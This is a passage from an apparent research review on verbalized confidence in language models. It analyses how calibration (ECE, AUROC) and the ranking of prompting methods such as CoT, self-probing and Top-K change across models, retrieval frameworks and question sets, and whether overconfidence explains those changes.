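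This reward can leave overconfidence in place because it doesn't penalize a model for stating a number that is too high. It doesn't directly favor high numbers either, and if it raises accuracy while the stated numbers stay the same, overconfidence will shrink. Wang and colleagues' results for three models are consistent with saturation surviving such training, but there are no figures for the same models before it, so the results can't show whether the training created the saturation, increased it or just failed to remove it.

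Tests may encourage overconfidence in a similar way. Lu and colleagues cite *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train the model to guess. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

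This argument better explains why a model answers when it should abstain than why it states a particular confidence. A test that ignores stated confidence gives a guess the same score whether the model states 20% or 100%. A model can therefore guess and still state realistic confidence. In ConfidenceBench, the better models came closer to underconfidence when they guessed at the unknowable questions and stated 25%.

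## How the methods' ranking changes between backbones

Two studies provide most of the evidence that the best elicitation method depends on the backbone. Xiong and colleagues varied the language model, while Lu and colleagues varied the reasoning framework. In both studies, some of the differences between methods are small enough to be due to chance.

### When the language model changes

Xiong and colleagues compared Vanilla prompting, CoT, self-probing, Multi-Step and Top-K on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with five question sets. They judged each method by its average rank and by how much it improved on Vanilla prompting. Self-probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4, and Top-K did best on GPT-3.5.

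The change in the top-ranked method may matter less than it seems. Xiong and colleagues describe Top-K as comparable to self-probing on GPT-4, and they recommend Top-K in practice because it needs one model call instead of two. They also found that the choice of prompt made less difference on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5.

The self-probing results appear only in a chart, but the other four methods have numerical results on GPT-3.5. Each cell below lists the ECE first and the AUROC second. The averages are calculated from these numbers.

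| Questions | Vanilla | CoT | Multi-Step | Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.59 |
| Working out dates | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.23 / 0.57 | 0.26 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.74 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.61 |
| Professional law | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.59 |
| Business ethics | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.30 / 0.56 | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.73 |
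| Average | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.24 / 0.55 | 0.24 / 0.60 | 0.18 / 0.65 |

The ranking changes between question sets even with the same language model. CoT has the lowest ECE on the math and date questions and the highest on business ethics. So if two language models have different best methods, that alone is weak evidence that the model affects the ranking. Stronger evidence would be a change between models that is larger than the changes between question sets.

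Top-K's lead in ECE is also uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives its ECE as 0.40 on both the math and the date questions, instead of 0.20 and 0.26. This raises its average ECE to 0.246, almost the same as the 0.250 that table gives for CoT. Top-K still leads in average AUROC, at 0.66 against 0.56.

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* provides stronger evidence that the language model matters. The benchmark covers 17 prompts, 11 models from 2024 and ten question sets. Three techniques made the confidence scores of small open models (7 or 8 billion parameters) much less reliable but improved those of a group of larger models that included GPT-4o: asking for four ranked guesses, putting several example confidences in the prompt, and combining techniques.

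For the small models, the most helpful change was to ask for "the probability that your answer is correct" instead of a confidence score. For the larger models, the best prompt combined this wording with five examples and a longer explanation of what the score means. This prompt reduced their ECE to about 0.07.

These results are averages across the ten question sets, with 1,000 questions drawn from each, so a single unusual set is unlikely to explain them. The ranking of some prompts changed with the language model, but the prompts tested didn't include self-probing. A method's rank can also depend on whose version of it researchers use. In the same benchmark, Tian and colleagues' basic prompt gave better-calibrated numbers than Xiong and colleagues' very similar Vanilla prompt, particularly on the larger models.

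### When the reasoning framework changes

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the question asks where George W. Bush lived as a child, and RoG supplies a few chains of facts that start from Bush as evidence. One leads to New Haven through his place of birth, and another leads to Midland through a place he lived. SubgraphRAG supplies a longer list of separate facts from the same part of the graph, including his nationality and several places he lived.

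They used questions from WebQSP, which require following at most two links in the knowledge graph, and from CWQ, which can require four. The table gives ECE in percentage points, so 27.7 means 0.277.

| Questions | Framework | Vanilla | CoT | Self-probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Model alone | 27.7 | 26.6 | 36.5 |
| WebQSP | RoG | 19.6 | 18.9 | 13.9 |
| WebQSP | SubgraphRAG | 11.1 | 10.6 | 12.3 |
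| CWQ | Model alone | 38.8 | 38.4 | 48.5 |
| CWQ | RoG | 27.4 | 27.6 | 38.0 |
| CWQ | SubgraphRAG | 39.9 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

Vanilla prompting and CoT never differ by more than 1.1 points, perhaps because Lu and colleagues' two prompts differ by only one sentence. But *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) also notes that asking for one answer without reasoning is competitive with more complex methods for many combinations of model, question set and measure.

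Most of the inconsistency comes from self-probing. On WebQSP, its ECE is 8.8 points higher than Vanilla's when the model answers alone and 1.2 points higher with SubgraphRAG, but 5.7 points lower with RoG. On CWQ, its ECE is 9.7 points higher than Vanilla's when the model answers alone and 10.6 points higher with RoG, but 0.8 points lower with SubgraphRAG.

The framework can't be the whole reason for these changes. With RoG, self-probing is the best of the three methods on WebQSP and by far the worst on CWQ. Here the methods' effectiveness varies as much between two question sets as between backbones.

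Using ACE instead of ECE preserves the large differences between methods but can reverse the small ones. On CWQ with SubgraphRAG, CoT has the lowest ECE (38.9, against 39.1 for self-probing), while self-probing has the lowest ACE (38.0, against 38.7 for CoT).

### Which differences are larger than chance

Lu and colleagues tested the statistical significance of their own framework's lead over its strongest competitor, but not of the differences among the three prompts. A rough estimate is still possible. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, chance variation in accuracy carries over directly to the ECE. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions, the standard error is

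$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

WebQSP has 1,628 test questions, so an accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.24/1628} \approx 0.012$, or about 1.2 percentage points. CWQ has 3,531 test questions, so the standard error at the same accuracy is about 0.8 points.

A difference between two methods contains the errors of both. If those errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one method, or about 1.7 points for WebQSP and 1.2 for CWQ. By the usual rule of two standard errors, a difference would need to exceed about 3.4 points on WebQSP or 2.3 on CWQ to count as real.

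| Questions | Framework | CoT minus Vanilla | Self-probing minus Vanilla | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Model alone | −1.1 | +8.8 | Self-probing only |
| WebQSP | RoG | −0.7 | −5.7 | Self-probing only |
| WebQSP | SubgraphRAG | −0.5 | +1.2 | Neither |
| CWQ | Model alone | −0.4 | +9.7 | Self-probing only |
| CWQ | RoG | +0.2 | +10.6 | Self-probing only |
| CWQ | SubgraphRAG | −1.0 | −0.8 | Neither |

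The estimate is approximate. The methods answer the same questions, so some of their errors should cancel, which would make smaller differences meaningful. CoT has a slightly lower ECE than Vanilla prompting in five of the six rows, and a question-by-question test might confirm a small advantage. The ECE also covers every answer the model lists, so the number of scored answers differs from the number of questions, and answers to the same question aren't independent. These issues probably don't matter for the four large differences, which are all more than three times the standard error.

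An explanation of Lu and colleagues' results therefore has to account for why self-probing is much worse than Vanilla prompting in three settings, better in one and about equal in two. It doesn't need to account for how Vanilla prompting and CoT rank against each other.

### The methods also change the answers

Asking for confidence separately, as self-probing does, seems to change which answers the model lists. When the model answered WebQSP questions alone, F1 was 50.2 with self-probing and 44.6 with Vanilla prompting. The model found slightly fewer of the right answers with self-probing (52.8% against 53.1%), so the higher F1 must have come from listing fewer wrong ones.

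The same thing happened with RoG on WebQSP, and on CWQ both with RoG and without evidence. In these four settings, F1 rose by 4.8 to 6.4 points while the share of right answers found fell. Self-probing gave fewer wrong answers in these settings, which are also the only ones where its ECE clearly differs from Vanilla's. With SubgraphRAG, F1 fell by 2 to 2.4 points.

Some of the difference in ECE may therefore come from which answers the model lists, rather than how it rates a given answer. A Vanilla reply can include doubtful extra answers at low confidence, such as Memphis at 0.2 when asked where Martin Luther King Jr. grew up. Leaving these out raises both the accuracy and the mean confidence of the remaining answers, and the ECE rises or falls depending on which increases more.

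Separating these effects requires keeping the answers fixed and changing only the request for confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this by comparing two verification prompts on the same answers. The method is related to self-probing, but the model verifies an answer it has already chosen.

When the answers differ, one can instead adjust for accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, do this for comparisons between language models. One of their methods gives the more accurate model's right answers less weight and its wrong answers more, until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's. If the accuracies are $a_A$ and $a_B$, with $a_A > a_B$, the weights for model A are

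$$w_{\text{right}} = \frac{a_B}{a_A}, \qquad w_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1 - a_B}{1 - a_A}.$$

They compared small and large models from the same family, and this adjustment reversed the ECE ranking in 53% of cases for verbalized confidence. A second control keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and a third has both models rate the same answers. Across all their comparisons that used verbalized confidence, including ones between reasoning and non-reasoning modes, the original winner stayed ahead under all three controls only 27.5% of the time.

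The same weighting can be used to compare two prompts. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 28% with Vanilla prompting and 80.3% with CoT. Weighting CoT's right answers by 0.35 and its wrong ones by 3.65 lowers its accuracy to 28%. CoT's mean confidence was about 90%, and its AUROC was 0.55, so its confidence was probably nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Weighting would therefore barely change its mean confidence. CoT's ECE would be about 0.62, close to Vanilla's 0.66, so nearly all of its advantage in ECE disappears.

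Top-K also lowered the ECE on the same questions, but its accuracy was only 22.8%, lower than Vanilla's, so better answers can't explain the improvement. If GPT-3.5 was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 94% with Vanilla prompting and either 42% or 63% with Top-K, depending on which of the two published ECE figures is right.

Adjusting for accuracy shows where a difference in ECE comes from, but it doesn't show which prompt is more useful. If a perfectly calibrated model always states 80%, reweighting its answers so that 28% are correct would make it look overconfident by 52 points. CoT is still a better choice than Vanilla prompting on GSM8K for someone who wants correct answers with realistic confidence.

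### Whether rankings by AUROC are more stable

In Xiong and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5, AUROC ranks the methods about as consistently across question sets as ECE does, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), is about 0.4 for both metrics when the four methods are ranked on five question sets.

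The methods rank differently on the two measures. Vanilla prompting has the worst ECE on four of the five question sets but the worst AUROC on only two. CoT has a lower ECE than Vanilla on four sets but a higher AUROC on only two. Top-K is the most consistent, with the best AUROC on every set except GSM8K.

Many of the AUROC differences are small compared with chance variation. The business ethics set in MMLU has only 100 questions, and with about two thirds of them answered correctly, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.06. The differences between Vanilla (0.55), CoT (0.56) and Multi-Step (0.60) on this set could easily be due to chance, though Top-K's 0.73 is harder to attribute to it.

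Later studies that use AUROC mostly compare types of confidence score, rather than prompts for verbalized confidence. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 methods, including Vanilla, CoT and Top-K prompts, on two language models that had to diagnose patients from partial information. Some of the methods that ask the model to assess itself did better than the alternatives on DDXPlus and MediTOD, but on MedQA such methods were markedly weaker than token probabilities and agreement among samples. Rankings by AUROC therefore also change, though here they changed between datasets, each of which had only 171 to 231 cases.

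Methods based on agreement among sampled replies perform more consistently. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) used 2,042 questions that each have several right answers, as many WebQSP questions do. Models overstated their confidence when asked for it, but the consistency of their replies predicted correctness reliably across models and tasks. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models, using measures of both ranking and calibration. How well a method worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Even so, two methods based on the similarity of sampled replies performed best overall, so the top of a ranking can stay the same even when the order of the other methods changes.

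Lu and colleagues report only calibration for the three prompts in their table, so we don't know whether changing the framework affects the prompts' AUROC ranking. Self-probing has a lower ECE with RoG on WebQSP, but it could be better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

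## Whether overconfidence explains the changing ranking

Lu and colleagues attribute the changing ranking to overconfidence in a single sentence. They don't explain how a tendency common to all models would make self-probing better than Vanilla prompting with one framework and worse with another. A fuller version of the argument might go like this:

1. Models state high confidence, and it changes little with the difficulty of the questions.
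2. Accuracy differs greatly between backbones.
3. ECE therefore mostly measures the distance between a nearly fixed confidence and a changing accuracy.
4. Each method changes accuracy and confidence by different amounts, so the method with the smallest distance depends on the backbone.

An invented example shows that this could happen. Vanilla prompting always produces a confidence of 90%, and its answers are right 50% of the time on backbone A and 90% on backbone B. CoT always produces 95%, and it raises accuracy to 70% on A but leaves it at 90% on B. Self-probing always produces 70% and does not change vanilla prompting's answers. Each method has only one confidence value, so its ECE on each backbone is the absolute difference between that value and its accuracy.

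| Method | Confidence | Accuracy on A | ECE on A | Accuracy on B | ECE on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 90 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| CoT | 95 | 70 | 25 | 90 | 5 |
| Self-probing | 70 | 50 | 20 | 90 | 20 |

Self-probing is best on A and worst on B, Vanilla prompting is the reverse, and CoT is in the middle on both.

### What a shared bias can change

Overconfidence shared by all the methods can't by itself change their ranking. If every method's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 20 points on every backbone, they would all tie. If the gap were always 10 points for one method and 20 for another, the first would always rank higher.

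Suppose two methods are overconfident in every bin. The difference between their ECEs is then

$$\text{ECE}_1 - \text{ECE}_2 = (\bar{c}_1 - \bar{c}_2) - (a_1 - a_2),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is mean confidence and $a$ is accuracy. Any overconfidence they have in common cancels out. The order can change only if the difference in confidence or the difference in accuracy changes between backbones. This is why CoT and Vanilla prompting swap places in the example. CoT's confidence is 5 points higher on both backbones, but its accuracy is 20 points higher only on A.

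Self-probing and Vanilla prompting swap places because self-probing gives confidence 20 points lower on both backbones, but only A is overconfident under Vanilla prompting. The reduction halves the overconfidence on A and leaves B underconfident by 20 points. When two methods give the same answers with fixed confidences $c_1 < c_2$, the method with the lower confidence has the lower ECE only if accuracy is below the midpoint, $(c_1 + c_2)/2$, which is 80% in this example.

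The ranking can change even when the methods are underconfident on average, because their confidence doesn't follow accuracy. Suppose one method always gives 40% confidence and another always gives 60%. The first has the lower ECE when accuracy is 45% (5 points against 15), and the second has the lower ECE when accuracy is 90% (30 points against 50). Averaged over the two cases, both methods are underconfident.

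### Whether confidence ignores difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well confidence follows difficulty on a task whose difficulty can be calculated. In its LifeEval test, the model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest probability any guess could have.

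They then measured how quickly overconfidence rises with difficulty. If a model makes the best possible guesses but never changes its confidence, its overconfidence rises by one point for each point of difficulty, a slope of 1. If its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy, the slope is 0.

| Models | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chat models (average) | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.73 |
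| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chat) | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| Five reasoning models (average) | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |

Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with difficulty, while the reasoning models' confidence mostly followed it. GPT-3.5-turbo, which generated the answers in Lu and colleagues' main table, is an old chat model, so its confidence may well have been just as insensitive. LifeEval makes difficulty unusually easy to recognize, because a 20-year range is obviously safer than a one-year range. A model may not recognize a hard trivia question as easily, so the slopes could be steeper on trivia.

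The 11 models' mean confidence across all question sets was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on science questions and SAT reading questions. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and it is common in people.

Michael and colleagues describe regression to the mean as the simplest explanation for the effect. If confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it will fall less than accuracy on hard questions and rise less on easy ones. This can happen without any general tendency toward overconfidence. For example, a model that always stated its average accuracy over all tests would have a signed gap of zero overall, but be overconfident on the hard tests and underconfident on the easy ones. This alone could change the ranking of the methods.

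### Whether accuracy determines the error

Accuracy differs greatly between frameworks. With Vanilla prompting on WebQSP, F1 was 44.6 when GPT-3.5-turbo answered alone, 67.1 with RoG and 77.3 with SubgraphRAG. If confidence were fixed and too high, ECE should fall as the answers improve, and on WebQSP it did, from 27.7 to 19.6 to 11.1.

CWQ doesn't fit this pattern. SubgraphRAG raised F1 from 29.5 to 52.2, but ECE went from 38.8 to 39.9. ECE is calculated from accuracy, not F1, but a 23-point rise in F1 probably means that a substantially larger share of the listed answers were right. If the model was overconfident in both settings, its confidence must have risen about as much as its accuracy. Evidence from the graph can therefore change confidence as well as accuracy, so adding a framework can do more than make the questions easier.

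How much accuracy matters also varies between language models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the main instruction-tuned models answered only 16% to 29% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Errors that large are mostly the gap between mean confidence and mean accuracy. But in ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, at 0.103, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%. A human tester who got only 70.5% right had a Brier score of 0.105.

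One could report each difference between backbones twice, once as measured and once adjusted for difficulty. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) recommends this for comparisons between languages. But the adjusted difference depends on the method of adjustment. On AfriMMLU, a set of questions in African languages, the gap between English and the African languages nearly disappeared when the English questions were hard enough that accuracy was the same in both. Most of the gap remained when the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English.

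### A large error with almost no wrong answers

An appendix to Lu and colleagues' paper contains a result that overconfidence can't explain. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo with Vanilla prompting on MetaQA, a set of film questions from *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (2017). Each question requires following one, two or three links in a knowledge graph. A two-link question might ask which other films a given film's director made. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions for each number of links.

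One variant of the DoublyCal framework gives the model chains of facts without saying how reliable they are. On two-link questions, this variant had an F1 of 97.7 and an ECE of 43.7. When the model answered the same questions with no evidence, it had an F1 of 15.7 and an ECE of 43.4. The ECEs are almost identical, but they can't come from the same kind of calibration error when the F1 scores are so far apart.

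Confidence can't exceed 100%, so with an accuracy of $a$, overconfidence can contribute at most $1 - a$ to ECE. F1 sets a minimum for accuracy. Let $P$ be the share of listed answers that are right. Even if the model finds every right answer, F1 for a question is at most $2P/(1+P)$, so $P$ is at least $F_1/(2 - F_1)$. The same bound holds for averages over questions, because this function is convex. For the two-link questions,

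$$\bar{P} \ge \frac{0.977}{2 - 0.977} \approx 0.955.$$

Overconfidence can therefore account for at most about 4.5 points of the ECE, and underconfidence must account for at least 39. The same calculation works for the other questions.

| Links | F1 | ECE | Minimum accuracy | Most that overconfidence can add | Least that underconfidence must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3 | 16.4 | 91.0 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
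| 2 | 97.7 | 43.7 | 95.5 | 4.5 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 57.2 | 67.1 | 32.9 | 24.3 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the full framework's low ECE on hard questions as reduced overconfidence. But the variant without evidence confidence, which they use as the comparison, appears seriously underconfident.

This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report mean confidence on MetaQA, and it depends on how the paper counts accuracy. The paper defines ECE over "all predictions" without saying whether a prediction is one answer or a whole reply. A prediction is probably one answer, in which case long lists count more in ECE than in F1, which gives every question equal weight. Even then, overconfidence could explain the whole 43.7 only if the wrong answers were concentrated in lists at least 16 times as long as the others. If the paper instead counts a reply as right when it contains any right answer,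 accuracy was 99.5%, and underconfidence is again the only explanation.

A marking error could also produce such a result. If the program accepted only one of two right answers, a model that listed both at 100% would appear to be right half the time and overconfident by 50 points. This is less likely because the full framework had an F1 of 97.9 and an ECE of 1.2 on the same questions. If faulty marking had cut its measured accuracy to about 50%, its confidence would also have to be about 50% for the ECE to be so low. Yet the evidence component learns to give a confidence of at least 0.75 to evidence that leads only to right answers.

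### Questions with several right answers

One possible cause of the underconfidence is that the model divides its confidence among several right answers. If it lists two right answers at 50% each, as though only one could be right, its accuracy is 100% and its mean confidence is 50%. When $k$ right answers share a total confidence of 1,

$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

If every listed answer were right, an average of about 1.8 answers per question would be enough to produce an ECE of 43.7. The explanation also fits the rise in ECE with the number of links, since each link can lead to several new answers. But Lu and colleagues don't report how many right answers the questions have, and longer chains are also harder in other ways.

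Their printed examples are only weak support. In the two examples without evidence confidence, the model's numbers add up to exactly 1, but that was appropriate because the question of where Martin Luther King Jr. grew up has one right answer. The prompt doesn't require this total, whereas the prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* includes the instruction that the scores "must sum to 1.0". *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which models listed several candidates and the confidences often added up to more than 1, so models don't always divide a fixed total.

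Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. They wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. They varied the number mostly by changing a condition in the question, such as the range of years in which someone won an award. Each question asks for only one answer.

The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-70B, with the signed gap in parentheses. The two-step method elicits confidence after the model has answered, much as self-probing does.

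| Right answers | Accuracy | Plain request | Top-K | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 94.8 (+46.8) | 81.9 (+33.9) | 63.6 (+15.6) |
| 2 | 55.4 | 94.7 (+39.3) | 73.9 (+18.5) | 60.9 (+5.5) |
| 4 | 59.9 | 93.1 (+33.2) | 62.1 (+2.2) | 56.1 (−3.8) |
| 6 | 61.7 | 92.3 (+30.6) | 56.9 (−4.8) | 54.4 (−7.3) |

Accuracy rose with the number of right answers, but confidence fell. It fell by 25 points with Top-K, which has the model list candidates side by side, and by only 2.5 points with the plain request. This fits the idea that listing right answers together leads a model to split its confidence among them. Lu and colleagues' Vanilla prompt also asks for a list. The split is far from equal, though, since 56.9% is much more than a sixth.

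In some formats, confidence can stay high even when a question has several right answers. When Yang and colleagues asked for all the right answers and one overall confidence score, rather than a score for each answer, Llama-3-8B's scores were still mostly above 80 out of 100.

The Llama-3.1-70B results also show overshooting in real data. On questions with one or two right answers, the two-step method has a smaller gap than Top-K. On questions with four or six, it is underconfident and Top-K has the smaller gap, though by only 1.6 to 2.5 points. The questions changed here rather than the backbone, but the reversal works in the same way as the one between self-probing and Vanilla prompting in the invented example.

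### Self-probing in Lu and colleagues' results

Lu and colleagues' results are mostly the opposite of what that example suggests. If self-probing worked as it does there, it would lower confidence and help most where Vanilla prompting was most overconfident. But GPT-3.5-turbo was clearly overconfident when it answered WebQSP questions alone, and self-probing raised its ECE. Accuracy also rose, so confidence must have risen by more.

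Their self-probing could plausibly raise confidence because it leaves the answer in the model's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a group of wrong answers for which models' stated confidence was near 0% when the answer was in the user's message but as high as 60% when it was in the model's turn.

RoG on WebQSP is the difficult case, because self-probing lowered ECE there by 5.7 points. Better answers don't explain the difference, since F1 rose only slightly more there than in the three settings where self-probing clearly raised ECE.

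Underconfidence would explain the changing ranking. If GPT-3.5-turbo was underconfident with RoG on WebQSP, as it seems to have been with similar evidence on MetaQA, raising its confidence would narrow the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The table shows what the signed gaps would be if all the errors in each setting had the same direction.

| Questions | Framework | Gap with Vanilla | Gap with self-probing | Change |
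|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Model alone | +27.7 | +36.5 | +8.8 |
| WebQSP | RoG | −19.6 | −13.9 | +5.7 |
| CWQ | Model alone | +38.8 | +48.5 | +9.7 |
| CWQ | RoG | +27.4 | +38.0 | +10.6 |

On this reading, self-probing raised confidence similarly in all four settings, and it lowered ECE only where confidence had been too low. The minus signs are a guess, because Lu and colleagues don't report signed gaps for RoG, and some bins could be overconfident while others are underconfident. But their explanation lacks the same evidence, and it doesn't account for why a method that left the model more overconfident in three settings would help in the fourth.

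Overconfidence better explains Xiong and colleagues' comparison of language models. GPT-3.5's average ECE was about twice GPT-4's, so GPT-3.5 probably had more overconfidence to remove. That would explain why Top-K did best on GPT-3.5 and why the choice of prompt mattered less on GPT-4. Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4 also fit this explanation. Asking for four guesses instead of one lowered GPT-4's ECE on SciQ and TruthfulQA but raised it on TriviaQA, which would make sense if GPT-4 had little overconfidence to remove on TriviaQA.

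### Prompts and noise

Some disagreements between studies may have causes other than the backbone. Lu and colleagues' prompts differ enough from Xiong and colleagues' that the results could differ even on the same model and questions.

Missing confidence values can also distort a comparison. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* points out that some replies contain no confidence value that a program can read. If researchers leave these replies out, and one method produces more of them than another, the two methods are scored on different sets of questions.

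Random variation in the confidence numbers is a less likely explanation for the large differences. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that a model's confidence on the same question varied across repeated requests, with an average standard deviation of 0.021 to 0.127 depending on the model and the questions. Even a standard deviation of 0.127 would move the mean confidence over WebQSP's 1,628 questions by only about $0.127/\sqrt{1628} \approx 0.003$, or 0.3 points. Self-probing's clear effects on ECE were much larger, between 5.7 and 10.6 points.

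### Poor discrimination is a separate problem

Overconfidence also can't explain most changes in a ranking by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences. In the invented example, the ranking by ECE reverses, but none of the methods would help find wrong answers on either backbone.

Wang and colleagues' results show the same problem in a real model. Top-K had the smallest signed gap on questions with six right answers. But when they mixed questions with different numbers of right answers, Top-K's AUROC fell from 0.607 to 0.484, slightly worse than chance, while the two-step method's fell only from 0.665 to 0.639. Top-K's confidence was highest on questions with one right answer, which the model got wrong most often.

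## Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought (CoT) even with a Vanilla prompt, so Vanilla and CoT prompting should give nearly the same result. The long reasoning could still make their stated confidence better or worse than an ordinary model's.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same four language models, each with about 32 billion parameters. The test used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA (factual questions with one clear reading), and the math and non-math parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two hard multiple-choice tests. Each model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and then chose one of ten confidence labels, such as "Highly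 likely", which stood for 0.8–0.9.

The reasoning model had better confidence estimates than its counterpart in 33 of the 36 comparisons and a lower AUROC in the other three. The count seems to leave out ECE on the multiple-choice sets. On MMLU-Pro math, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had a better Brier score and AUROC than Qwen2.5 but a slightly worse ECE (0.105 against 0.094), so requiring a better ECE as well would lower the count to 32.

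Higher accuracy explains some of these improvements in calibration. On SuperGPQA math, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 11.5 points lower than Qwen2.5's, and its accuracy was 10.7 points higher. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence was almost the same, at about 71%.

The factual questions are a better test because reasoning changes accuracy less on them. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its counterpart GLM-4 got 64%, but GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Under the same assumption about the bins, mean confidence was about 78% for GLM-Z1 and 89% for GLM-4, so the models differed more in confidence than in accuracy.

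Qwen3 should give the cleanest comparison, because the same model can run with or without its thinking mode. But in Yoon and colleagues' main results, its thinking-mode figures are identical to those for QwQ, a different reasoning model, on all six question sets. This is probably a copying error. The reported figures have thinking lowering Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.207 to 0.063 and raising its AUROC from 0.650 to 0.807. On NonambigQA, ECE falls from 0.403 to 0.226 and AUROC rises from 0.572 to 0.757. Without Qwen3, the count is 27 of 30.

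A separate experiment, in which the models chose a verbal label with no probability attached, supports the direction of the Qwen3 result. Thinking lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

The calibration advantage also depends on the format of the stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues repeated the test with a plain number, such as 0.95, instead of a label. The table shows the results on NonambigQA.

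| Ordinary / reasoning model | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 0.217 | 0.306 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| EXAONE 3.5 / EXAONE Deep | 0.357 | 0.330 | 0.647 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off / on | 0.379 | 0.380 | 0.659 | 0.725 |

With plain numbers, the reasoning models were still better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only EXAONE Deep had a lower ECE than its counterpart. GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than its counterpart in the main test but a higher one here. On TriviaQA, all four reasoning models still had a lower ECE than their counterparts, though sometimes by only one or two points. The improvement in discrimination therefore looks more robust than the improvement in calibration.

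### Which part of the reasoning helps

To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and had the model state its confidence again. They used GPT-4.1 to remove either hedging phrases such as "I think" or passages where the model explored other answers and backtracked. Accuracy stayed within about one point of the original in every edited version, and fell by about three points without any reasoning.

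| Reasoning before the confidence | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No exploration or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

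Without exploration and backtracking, ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but raised its AUROC. Without those phrases, the model gave almost every TriviaQA answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right.

The experiment shows that the model's stated confidence depends on the doubts it has written down. It doesn't prove that exploring alternatives improves the model's judgment as it reasons, because the edit that removed exploration kept only the text that supported the final answer. A model that reads a one-sided case for an answer might well become more confident in it.

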